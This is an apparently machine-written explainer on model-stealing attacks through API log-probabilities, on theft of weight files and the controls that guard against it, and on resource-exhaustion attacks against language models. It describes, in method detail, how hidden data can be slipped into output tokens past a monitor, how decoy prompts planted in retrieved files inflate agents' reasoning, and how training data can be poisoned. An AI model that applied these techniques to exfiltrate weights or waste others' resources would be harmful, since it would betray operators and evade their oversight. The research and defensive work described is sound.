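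Besides text, an API may return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely next tokens. It may also let customers set a logit bias, a number the API adds to a token's logit before applying the softmax. Customers can ban a token with a large negative bias or force it with a large positive one. Both options have ordinary uses, but together they exposed the model's last layer.

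### Counting the hidden dimensions

For each prompt, a language model calculates a hidden state g, a list of h numbers that represents the text so far. The last layer is a matrix W with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and it turns the hidden state into logits:

z = W · g

The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden dimension, h. LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096. Its 32,000 logits can't vary independently, because they are all computed from the same 4,096 numbers.

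Suppose a toy model has four tokens (A, B, C and D) and h = 2, and the columns of W are (1, 0, 1, 2) and (0, 1, 1, −1).

| Prompt | Hidden state (secret) | Logits for A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0) |
| 2 | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 5) |
| 3 | (5, 5) | (5, 5, 10, 5) |

Every logit vector is a combination of the same two columns, so the third logit vector is a combination of the first two (twice the first plus the second). The three vectors therefore have rank 2, and further prompts will never raise the rank. An attacker who sees only the logits can conclude that h = 2.

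In a real model, rounding errors prevent a new vector from being an exact combination of the earlier ones. Carlini and colleagues therefore used singular value decomposition, which finds the perpendicular directions in a set of vectors and measures how far the vectors extend along each, called the singular value. The h real directions have large singular values and the rounding errors have tiny ones, so the attacker estimates h by counting the values before the sharpest drop. The count was within one of the true dimension for five of six open models. For GPT-2 Small it was 757 instead of 768, because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

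The same decomposition gives W·G, where G is an unknown invertible h × h matrix. In the toy case, the attacker can use the first two logit vectors as the columns of a substitute for W. The substitute produces the third logit vector from the hidden state (2, 1) rather than (5, 5), as with the real matrix. In general, W·G applied to the hidden state G⁻¹·g gives exactly the same logits as W applied to g.

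### Rebuilding the full logits

No production API that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned complete logits. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for the five likeliest tokens, but an attacker could use the bias to push any token into the top five. A log-probability equals the (biased) logit minus a term that is the same for every token in that reply, so the attacker compares each token with a reference token R, usually the likeliest one. If the attacker adds a bias B to token i and the API returns y_i and y_R, the shared term cancels:

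z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B

For example, the attacker adds 20 to a rare token's logit, and the API returns almost 0 for that token and −11 for R. The rare token's biased logit is therefore 11 above R's, so its unbiased logit is 9 below R's. The attacker can treat R's logit as 0, since adding the same number to all logits doesn't change the probabilities.

Each query reveals the logits of four tokens this way, so a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 25,000 queries per prompt. Finding only the hidden dimension h takes fewer queries, because the attacker needs the logits of just over h tokens per prompt. For a dimension of 2,048, that means about 2,048 tokens on each of about 2,048 prompts, or roughly a million queries at four tokens each.

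OpenAI gave Carlini and colleagues permission to attack five models and confirmed that all five recovered dimensions were correct.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (not carried out) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
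| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

For ada and babbage, the recovered weights differed from the real ones by less than 0.001 on average, once the researchers had corrected for the unknown matrix G. (The paper's text claims that the full attack worked on all five models, but its results table marks it as not implemented on the other three, to protect their weights.)

### What OpenAI and Google changed

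According to the researchers' blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), they found the method in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it until October 2023. They notified the vulnerable services that December. Google changed its API after the standard 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both limited queries that combine log-probabilities with a logit bias. Anthropic had never offered a logit bias, so its models were not exposed.

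A customer reported in the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now* that, after OpenAI's change, the bias still influenced which token the model chose but no longer altered the log-probabilities. An attacker could then see log-probabilities only for the tokens that were already most likely. These tokens differ from prompt to prompt, so the attacker could no longer match up the replies token by token and count their dimensions. OpenAI also seems to have raised the number of visible tokens from five to 20 at about that time, as a user noted in *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*.

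The change made the attack require more queries but didn't prevent it. An attacker can raise a token's bias until the model chooses that token, and the bias needed shows how far its logit was below the top one. The best version of this method took 3.7 queries per logit in the researchers' tests, compared with 0.25 for the original attack. Removing the logit bias would stop both attacks, but customers use it to control what a model writes. Carlini and colleagues suggested a list of banned tokens as a partial replacement.

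Carlini and colleagues also considered adding noise to the logits. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) tested this on a toy model with 64 hidden dimensions. Even when the noise was about as large as the logits themselves, the attack still found 64 dimensions. The error in the recovered matrix grew in proportion to the noise, so noise can make the stolen weights less accurate, but it would probably ruin the model's answers before it hid the dimension. Adding extra dimensions with small random values can mislead the attacker with less damage to the answers. Carlini and colleagues used this method to make GPT-2 Small appear to have 1,024 dimensions instead of 768.

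### Identifying a model from its logits

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) developed a very similar attack at the same time in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, but focused more on using it to check on providers. In the toy model, C's logit is always A's plus B's, and D's is always twice A's minus B's, for every prompt. A reply with the logits (1, 2, 4, 0) must have come from another model. A large model has thousands of such relations, and two separately trained models are very unlikely to share them all.

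Finlayson and colleagues tested this on Pythia-70m, an open model whose developers published many intermediate versions from its training. An output from one version satisfied that version's relations, but not those of the versions just before and after it. The relations also reduce the number of queries needed, because someone who has measured A and B in the toy model can calculate C and D. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that getting a full output from a model like GPT-3.5 would take about 800 queries instead of at least 20,000.

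A customer who records both the logits and the relations can detect updates that the provider hasn't announced:

| Logits for the same prompt | Relations between logits | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | No update |
| Changed | Unchanged | A new hidden prompt, or retraining that left the last layer alone |
| Changed | Changed in a few directions | A LoRA update, which fine-tunes a model by adding a small correction to its weights |
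| Changed | Changed throughout | Full fine-tuning |

Finlayson and colleagues had no efficient method for recognising a LoRA update. The same comparison can expose a company that sells someone else's open model as its own. A match is strong evidence, but a mismatch doesn't clear the company, since a little fine-tuning changes the relations being compared. Auditors also need the full logits, so restricting access to them to hinder theft also hinders audits.

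Their estimate of GPT-3.5-turbo's size is less convincing. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs and saw the singular values drop between 4,600 and 4,650. Because developers usually choose powers of two, they guessed that the true dimension was 4,096 and that corrupted outputs had inflated the count. Other models of that width have about 7 billion parameters, so they inferred a similar number of active parameters for GPT-3.5-turbo. But the dimensions of babbage-002 (1,536) and GPT-2 XL (1,600) are not powers of two. OpenAI asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish the true figure, so nobody outside OpenAI can check the guess. A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, could also be much larger than its width suggests.

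Someone who has extracted the relations can also forge the fingerprint by making up logits that satisfy them. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) proposed using a second property that is harder to copy. Nearly all current models scale the hidden state to a fixed length before the last layer, which puts it on a sphere. Many also apply a fixed stretch and shift. W maps the result to an ellipsoid, and every logit vector from the model lies on its surface. In tests on four open models, each output lay far closer to its own model's ellipsoid than to those of the other three.

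Finding that ellipsoid from outside takes about 8.4 million full outputs for a model with 4,096 dimensions, because the ellipsoid has about that many free parameters and each output gives only one equation. Finding the relations takes only about 4,096 outputs. The time needed to fit the ellipsoid also grows with the sixth power of the dimension. Finlayson and colleagues fitted one for a model with 64 dimensions, and 4,096 dimensions would take about 69 billion times as long. A provider could therefore give the ellipsoid as a secret key to a trusted auditor, who could then verify outputs without seeing the prompts or the rest of the model.

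Knowing the ellipsoid would also determine W up to a rotation rather than up to any invertible matrix, but the same cost makes this impractical for large models. Finlayson and colleagues can't exclude a faster way to forge outputs. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) proposes a signature based on how a model ranks tokens, which changes whenever the weights change. It proves that this signature is computationally hard to forge under the paper's own definition, but leaves open whether someone could forge individual outputs.

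### Why one layer is not a copy

In LLaMA 7B, the last layer has 32,000 × 4,096 = 131 million parameters, about 2% of the total. The other 98% turn a prompt into a hidden state, and an attacker who stole only the last layer would still have to build them. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer, though its width gives a rough idea of the model's size and its weights might help with other attacks.

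The method doesn't extend directly to the next layer down, because it relies on the output being a linear function of the hidden state. Earlier layers contain nonlinear steps, so their outputs don't have to stay within a small set of directions.

Khilar argues that some of the lower weights are impossible to recover. In another toy model, 1,792 of the 2,048 parameters in one matrix could change without affecting any output, because no possible input made use of them. No query can reveal such values, but a thief doesn't need them, since any other values would work equally well. The argument therefore rules out copying the weights exactly but leaves open the possibility of building a functionally equivalent model. The toy model is also far smaller than any model in commercial use.

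### What APIs returned in 2026

Providers differed widely in how many token probabilities they returned. In *Beyond Indistinguishability*, Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026) list GPT-5 and Claude as returning none, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service as returning the top five, and GPT-4 and Google's Gemini as returning the top 20. According to its reference page, *Create chat completion*, OpenAI's chat API still offered up to 20 log-probabilities and a logit bias from −100 to 100 in October 2026, though support varied by model.

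Actual behaviour was less consistent. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users reported that GPT-5.1 and several later models returned log-probabilities for the chosen token, but requests for two or more alternatives often caused server errors. Some other GPT-5 models returned only an error message that reasoning models don't support log-probabilities.

Even a short list of scores can leak information about the input. In *What do your logits know?* (2026), classifiers trained on a model's 20 highest logits could often predict details of the input that the question hadn't asked about. They were more accurate than chance, but less accurate than classifiers with fuller access to the model.

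The same kind of leakage can expose a system prompt, the hidden instructions that an operator places before the user's messages. Users sometimes get a model to repeat these instructions, but an attacker can also recover them from log-probabilities. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) shows that slightly more than h log-probabilities contain all the information in the final hidden state, which depends on the hidden instructions as well as the user's text. A second model can learn to reconstruct the prompt from that information. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) counts prompts among the parts of language models that researchers have stolen, although a system prompt is configuration rather than part of the trained weights. A competitor could paste the prompt into another model, but this would not reproduce the abilities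 of the original model. The operator can rewrite a leaked prompt in minutes, but that does not undo the exposure of any password or customer data it contained.

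## Theft of weight files, 2023–2026

Outsiders have recovered only the last layer of production language models by querying them. The weight file contains every layer, so a thief who copies it from the owner's servers has the whole model.

### What the file gives a thief

Unlike a surrogate, a copied weight file gives the same answers as the original on every input, apart from small rounding differences between machines, and the thief pays nothing for training or queries. Running the model still costs money. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, far more than any single GPU can hold in memory, so the thief needs a cluster.

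Once a model's weights are stolen, its owner can no longer see how people use the stolen copy. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* notes that Anthropic could ban accounts that misused Claude because Claude runs on a system the company oversees. The owner of a stolen model has no such control over a copy running on someone else's hardware.

A thief can also remove the safeguards by fine-tuning the model on examples of it complying with requests it would normally refuse. Safety training mostly teaches a model when to refuse and leaves its underlying knowledge in place, so undoing it takes far less computation than the original training. A surrogate may never have learned to refuse, but it will often lack some of the victim model's abilities too.

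A weight file doesn't include the training data, the training code or the methods behind them. So a thief can't easily build the next version, and the stolen model loses value as newer ones come out.

### LLaMA and Miqu

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a set of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers it approved case by case. In early March someone posted a link to download the weights on 4chan. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary model.

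The largest version takes up 130 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The copies spread by torrent, a system in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another, so there was no central server to shut down. Meta sent takedown requests but couldn't recall the copies. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, the company defended its release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution thought the leak had produced the worst combination, a model still fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious actor who looked for it.

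In the second leak, on or about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a 70-billion-parameter model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, then confirmed that it was an old Mistral model, built on Meta's Llama 2. He blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access, VentureBeat reported.

Mensch described the leaked copy as watermarked and quantised. The watermark didn't stop anyone from running the model. Quantising means storing each parameter with fewer bits. At 16 bits each, 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes, and at 4 bits they take up 35, so a thief who takes a quantised copy has much less data to move. The rounding makes a model slightly worse, but The Decoder reported that in most early tests by users, Miqu did at least as well as Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model at the time.

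Meta and Mistral had given the weights to outsiders, so neither leak required anyone to break into the developer's systems. Once the files were shared, a single careless recipient could expose them.

### The Ding case

The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, often comes up in discussions of weight theft, though it didn't concern a weight file. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he took confidential information about Google's AI chips, its GPU systems, a custom networking component, and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer.

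Ding began uploading files to a personal Google Cloud account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. Prosecutors said at trial that he had transferred more than 500 confidential files, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. During this time he was also pursuing business in China, where he founded a company that proposed to develop systems for training large models. Prosecutors also alleged that an intern used his Google badge while he was away to make it appear that he was at the office.

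In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence didn't show that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison. The guideline range was zero to six months, which the judge considered too low (Infobae, *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales*, 2026). The sentence also included two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing, and the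 US State Department has sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

The August ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. At sentencing, the judge called it systematic and brazen. If the earlier description is more accurate, an insider without much skill copied secrets out of Google for almost a year.

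The case is less informative about how well Google protects its weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that technical know-how is scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, whereas weights are a single digital object. A company can put that object behind special controls and slow the removal of a 2-terabyte file by limiting outbound traffic, but such a limit would hardly delay a few thousand pages.

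### No public theft of a frontier model

As of early October 2026, there was no publicly confirmed theft or leak of a frontier model's weights. Anthropic had three security failures in the spring of 2026 that could be mistaken for one:

- In March it left details of an unreleased model in an unsecured data store, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model*, revealed.
- The same month, a packaging error exposed about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, according to OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026).
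- In April it investigated how members of a private online forum had gained access to Mythos, a model it had restricted to selected companies. They had gone through a computer system for Anthropic's outside vendors, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*. Using a model this way doesn't give the user its weights.

The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that no theft has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. A government that stole a model would have good reason to keep quiet, and the owner might too.

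### RAND's five security levels

The standard reference on protecting weights is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report for the research organisation RAND by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. It identifies 38 methods of attack, which fall into nine categories according to Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain*. These include running unauthorised code, for example through an unpatched software flaw, and compromising existing credentials, such as an employee's password. Others are physical access to the machines, attacks through suppliers, and the recruitment or blackmail of staff.

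The report also defines five security levels by the attackers that each should stop. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, summarise them as follows:

| Level | Attackers that a system at this level can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
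| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions, in most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable institutions, in most of their top-priority operations |

The wording for SL5 is weaker than for the other levels. The owner of an SL5 system could "plausibly" claim that it would stop these attacks.

Outsiders cannot easily tell which level any developer has reached. In its July 2026 report on technical know-how, RAND said that the measures for the lower levels resemble industry best practice, which most frontier developers "might already be implementing". Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, designed their 2025 proposal to help move from SL3 to SL4 and lay the groundwork for SL5, which suggests that the top two levels were still goals at that time.

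In the spring of 2026, US senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They asked whether each was confident it could prevent weight theft by attackers backed by the Chinese state, and whether it had a way to report a theft to the government. The companies had until 20 May to answer, according to *中共間諜多招竊取AI技術*, a report in Taiwan's *Liberty Times* (盧, 2026).

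### Fewer people, fewer programs

The simplest protection is to let fewer people read the file. Suppose that each person with access has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking it or losing a password to an intruder. With 1,000 such people, the chance of at least one failure in a year is

1 − 0.999^1000 = 63%

With 20 people, the risk is 2%. Real risks aren't independent or equal, but the number of people matters a great deal in any version of the calculation. At Ding's trial, the defence argued that many of the documents had been available to a wide range of Google employees and contractors.

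The same reasoning applies to software, since a flaw in any program that can read the weights may expose them. A developer can give researchers an interface that runs their experiments and returns the results without letting them open the file. It can also require a second person to approve any copying. These restrictions slow research, because engineers often want to inspect or change weights directly.

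Confidential computing protects the weights from people who control the machine. The file stays encrypted in storage and in main memory, and only the processor decrypts it, inside a protected area. To get the decryption key, the processor must first produce a signed fingerprint of the software it has loaded. A separate server releases the key only if the fingerprint is on an approved list, so a rogue administrator who installs a modified program doesn't get the key.

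The owner still depends on the chip's design and the approved software, either of which may contain a flaw. The approved software also has to send answers to customers, so an attacker who takes control of it can try to send out the weights the same way.

### Limiting outbound traffic

Weight files are very large, so the owner can gain time by limiting how fast data leaves the data centre. A file of S bytes over a connection of R bits per second takes

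t = 8S / R

seconds. For a 2-terabyte file at 1 gigabit per second, that is 16,000 seconds.

| Data to move | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days |
| 0.5 terabytes (the same model, quantised from 16 bits to 4) | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days |

A thief could finish overnight at the faster speed, while the slower one gives the security team days or weeks to notice. Quantising the model first cuts that time by three quarters.

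The limit has to apply to all servers combined. Rinberg and colleagues consider an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and sends a different ten-thousandth of the weights from each. If each server had its own limit of 10 megabits per second, the attacker could send all 2 terabytes in under three minutes.

The same connection carries answers to customers. A limit of 10 megabits per second allows 108 gigabytes a day, but a large provider may need to send its customers several times that. Rinberg and colleagues use the example of a service that sends 1,000 gigabytes a day. Its limit would have to be at least 93 megabits per second, and an attacker who could replace all the answers with pieces of a 2-terabyte file would get the whole file out in two days.

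### Data hidden in ordinary answers

An answer full of random-looking characters would be easy to catch, so a careful attacker would use steganography, hiding data in something that looks normal. Suppose a model assigns "big" and "large" about the same probability in some sentence. A compromised server could write "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1. An accomplice posing as a customer could collect the bits, and a filter that looks for strange text would not detect them.

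Rinberg and colleagues proposed checking whether the server chose its words honestly. Language models normally pick tokens partly at random, but the randomness comes from a seed, a starting number that determines every later "random" value. In one common method, the software adds a seeded noise value g_i to each token's logit z_i, after dividing the logit by a temperature T that controls how random the choice is. It then picks the token with the highest total:

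chosen token = the i that maximises z_i / T + g_i

Suppose T is 1, the logits are 2.0 for "big" and 1.9 for "large", and the noise values are 0.3 and 0.7 respectively. The totals are 2.3 and 2.6, so an honest server must output "large". A separate, trusted server that has the seed can repeat the calculation for a random sample of answers. Because it already has the full text, it can check all the tokens in one pass, which is usually several times faster than generating them.

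The check can't be exact because GPUs add numbers in varying orders, which changes the rounding. If the two totals were 2.3000 and 2.3001, an honest server might pick either token. The method therefore estimates how likely an honest server would be to produce each token with that seed, and flags the unlikely ones. An attacker can avoid detection only by hiding data in the small variation expected from an honest server.

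On Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, the check cut the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5%. Stealing a 1-terabyte model through 1,000 gigabytes of daily traffic would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. The false-alarm rate is given as below 1% in the paper's abstract and as 0.01% in its introduction. The guarantee assumes that the trusted server and the logs are secure, the attacker can't predict which answers the server will check, and no data leaves by another route, such as the timing of replies.

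Rinberg and colleagues left open how to combine the evidence from many answers. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tried the simplest rule, raising an alarm at the first token that the method classes as dangerous. A token counted as dangerous only if it was both unlikely given the seed and outside the model's top eight choices. On all four models they tested, this rule missed every attack by someone who didn't know the seed, because the attacker used only top-eight choices. It also raised a false alarm on every stream of honest answers, because honest sampling sometimes picked a lower choice and a rounding difference then made that token look unlikely given the seed.

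Their replacement keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each answer, it checks for a suspicious event, such as a wrong token where the two leading totals were far apart, and multiplies the score by

1 + λ(A − q)

Here A is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if not, q is an upper estimate of how often it occurs in honest answers, and λ sets the size of the bet. With q = 0.1 and λ = 5, an answer with the event multiplies the score by 5.5, and an answer without it halves the score. If the event occurs in 10% of honest answers, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so honest traffic doesn't raise the score on average. If an attack raises the rate to 60%, the score typically passes 200 after about seven answers.

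The real detector averages seven such scores and raises an alarm at 200. The chance of a false alarm is at most 1% however long it runs, provided the prompts, model and software stay like those used to estimate q. It caught every simulated attack by someone who didn't know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model, and raised no false alarms.

An attacker who knows the seed can restrict hidden bits to places where the totals are nearly tied, which is where honest errors usually occur. The detector still caught every such attack on one model at 0.026 bits per token. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it caught none within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits per token, because that model's honest errors were more frequent and less concentrated at near-ties.

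At 0.03 bits per token, leaking a 2-terabyte weight file would take about 530 trillion tokens. If a token averages four bytes of text, a service that sends 1,000 gigabytes a day would take nearly six years to leak the file, by which time the model would probably be obsolete. A thief who already has an encrypted backup of the weights would need only the encryption key. A 256-bit key takes about 8,500 tokens to leak, far fewer than the 250 answers in the test contained.

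### Models on phones and chips

A developer who puts a model on a customer's device can't rely on these network limits. An app that works offline has to include the model's weights, and if the developer hasn't encrypted them, anyone can unpack the app and copy the file. Encryption makes this harder, but the app must decrypt the weights to use them, and someone with full control of the device may be able to read them from memory then.

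Even if the weights never leave a protected chip, an attacker who has the device can estimate them from the chip's electromagnetic emissions, which vary slightly with the numbers it is processing. The attacker feeds in known inputs, records the signal while the chip multiplies them by a secret weight, and calculates the signal that each possible value of the weight would produce. The value whose calculated signal best matches the recordings is probably right. An 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values, and the attacker can test one weight at a time, so the work grows in proportion to the number of weights.

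Timing usually reveals less. Larger layers take longer, so a series of time measurements can show how many layers a network has and roughly how big they are. This could still help someone planning to copy the model through queries, since many exact extraction attacks require knowing the architecture. Chip designers can blur both signals by adding random delays or mixing random numbers into the calculation, though this somewhat reduces speed and battery life.

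## Overloading language models and running up their bills, 2023–2026

The sponge examples of 2020 slowed translation models because the length of the output depended on the input. Large language models have the same weakness, and they usually run on shared hardware, so one customer's very long request can delay everyone else's.

### How a server spends its resources

A language-model server first processes the prompt's tokens in parallel, since it has them all from the start, and then generates the answer one token at a time. To use the hardware efficiently, the server groups many customers' requests into a batch, and a single pass through the weights produces the next token for each request.

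The server also stores some intermediate results in GPU memory for every token it has read or written, so that it doesn't have to recalculate them on each pass. This store is called the key-value (KV) cache. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, stores 2,048 numbers per token in each of its 80 layers, which takes about 330 kilobytes per token at two bytes per number. A million tokens take up about 330 gigabytes, more than twice as much as the model's weights.

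Suppose a server has room for 1,000,000 cached tokens. If an ordinary request takes up 2,000 tokens, including its answer, the server can work on 500 at once. Fifty hostile requests that have grown to 16,000 tokens each take up 800,000, so only 100 ordinary requests fit and the other 400 have to wait.

Long requests also occupy the memory for longer. If a request has p prompt tokens and n output tokens, and the server generates v tokens per second for it, its use of memory over time is roughly

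(p + n/2) · n/v

At 50 tokens per second, an ordinary request with 1,500 prompt tokens and 500 output tokens runs for 10 seconds and uses 17,500 token-seconds. A hostile request with 100 prompt tokens and 15,900 output tokens runs for more than five minutes and uses about 2.56 million token-seconds, 146 times as much. It generates only 32 times as many output tokens, so a flat price per token doesn't reflect the burden on the server.

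An attacker who is billed by the token pays for the tokens the attack wastes. The attack is cheaper for the attacker when someone else pays for those tokens, as with a free chatbot, a flat-rate subscription, or an application whose operator buys tokens from a model provider and lets the model read strangers' documents.

### Prompts that keep a model writing

A language model stops writing when it generates an end token or reaches its output limit. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on*, searched for prompts that make the end token unlikely. Their method, Engorgio, needs the weights of the target or a similar model. It starts with a random prompt and adjusts the prompt and an imagined continuation together to minimise

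L_esc + λ · L_sm

L_esc adds up the probability of the end token at every position. L_sm is low if the model would have predicted each token from the ones before it, which keeps the search from settling on a continuation the model would never generate. The attacker then sends only the prompt, which is 32 tokens long by default.

Dong and colleagues tested 13 open models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters. On Samantha, a chat model with a limit of 4,096 tokens, the average length of prompt and answer together rose from 314 tokens to 3,952, or nearly 13 times. On LLaMA-2-7B it rose by only 25%, from 819 to 1,024, because the researchers had set a limit of 1,024 and ordinary prompts already came close to it. (The abstract's range of 2 to 13 times leaves out such cases.)

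The attack also became less reliable as the output became more random. On StableLM, 98% of the answers reached the limit at a temperature of 0.1, but only 33% did at 0.7. Adding a plain request for a long answer raised the rate at 0.7 to 83%.

Dong and colleagues ran StableLM on rented cloud hardware to see the effect on other users. One attacker among ten users, or five among a hundred, was enough to cause long delays. Normal requests spent much longer in the queue, although the model took no longer than usual to answer them.

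AutoDoS, the attack described in *Crabs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), works without access to the target model's weights. It used GPT-4o to divide a question into a large tree of sub-questions, then asked the target for a detailed answer to each. If the target skipped some sub-questions, another model revised the accompanying instructions. The prompt also understated how long the answer would be, because some models cut short replies that look too long.

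The answers reached the output limit on GPT-4o mini (16,384 tokens) and Ministral 8B (8,192 tokens). On Ministral, response time rose from 0.6 to 147 seconds, a factor of 250. On Gemma it rose from 4.6 to 94 seconds, a factor of only 20, mainly because Gemma's ordinary answers took longer. The delays are therefore easier to compare than the ratios. In a server simulation, the attack used more than 16 times as much memory as normal requests.

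An attacker can also make a model write longer answers by poisoning its training data. In *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks against Large Language Models*, Gao and colleagues (2024) found that a chat model told to repeat something endlessly soon stops, because its fine-tuning data contained only answers of limited length. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on data that included a single example with an extremely long answer, for less than a dollar. The models then produced up to 16,000 tokens, compared with about 500 before. To attack someone else's model this way, an attacker has to get the example into the victim's training data, which is plausible if a company fine-tunes its model on users' conversations or downloaded datasets.

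### Decoy problems for reasoning models

A reasoning model can waste thousands of tokens and still give a short, correct answer, and users may not notice because the provider usually hides most or all of the reasoning trace. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) exploits this by placing a decoy problem in text that an application retrieves, such as a web page. The model solves the decoy in its reasoning trace, then answers the user's question normally.

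Problems that people find easier can make better decoys than harder ones. Three reasoning models used an average of 21,080 tokens on a Sudoku but 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar and colleagues suggest that models use the most tokens on tasks with many small steps that they can check and redo. Their main decoy was a Markov decision process, which involves calculating the long-run value of different choices when the outcomes are partly random.

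The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens without and with a decoy that fits any document. The models answered FreshQA questions from long Wikipedia articles and SQuAD questions from short passages.

| Model | FreshQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 570 → 7,150 (13×) | 160 → 7,440 (46×) |
| Gemini 2.5 | 450 → 5,820 (13×) | 160 → 6,120 (39×) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 550 → 3,190 (6×) | 220 → 4,450 (20×) |
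| GPT-5 | 560 → 3,610 (6×) | 150 → 2,940 (20×) |
| Claude 3.7 | 340 → 1,710 (5×) | 140 → 2,870 (20×) |

The attack made o1 use about the same number of extra tokens on both datasets. The ratio for SQuAD is much higher because its questions are easier and normally need little reasoning. Accuracy changed by no more than five percentage points in any of these tests.

Decoys written for a specific document worked better. On GPT-5, the best of them raised reasoning to 15,500 tokens, 24 or 28 times the normal amount, depending on which of the paper's two baselines is right.

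Kumar and colleagues later tested coding agents by hiding decoys in the files that the agents read. Reasoning tokens rose as much as 12.7-fold for OpenCode running the model Kimi K2.6, 4.3-fold for Codex and 2.8-fold for Claude Code. The abstract gives a maximum of 17-fold, which doesn't match these results. Counting only reasoning tokens understates the cost for Claude Code, whose other output also rose 4.2-fold because the agents tended to write extra files to solve the decoy. All the finished programs still passed their tests.

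Newer models were not more resistant. Under the same attack, Claude Fable 5 used 3,900 reasoning tokens, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7, and GPT-5 used 3,610, compared with 2,180 for o3-mini.

### Agents that keep calling tools

An output limit applies to one answer, but an agent may call the model dozens of times for a single task. If each call can produce up to M tokens, n calls can produce up to n · M tokens. Many agents use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets outside companies supply them. The owner of a tool can therefore influence how often an agent calls it.

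Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, changed the text that a tool shows to an agent but not what the tool does. The altered tool makes the agent write out a long list at each of a series of numbered steps before returning the correct result. A search algorithm tried many small wording changes and kept those that produced the longest runs without making the agent fail its task.

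On six open or downloadable models, the attack raised output per task to between 57,000 and 90,000 tokens. The largest proportional increase was 658-fold, for Mistral Large, which normally needed 87 tokens. Llama 3.3 70B's output rose from 260 to 81,830 tokens, but it still completed 96% of its tasks, compared with 98% without the attack.

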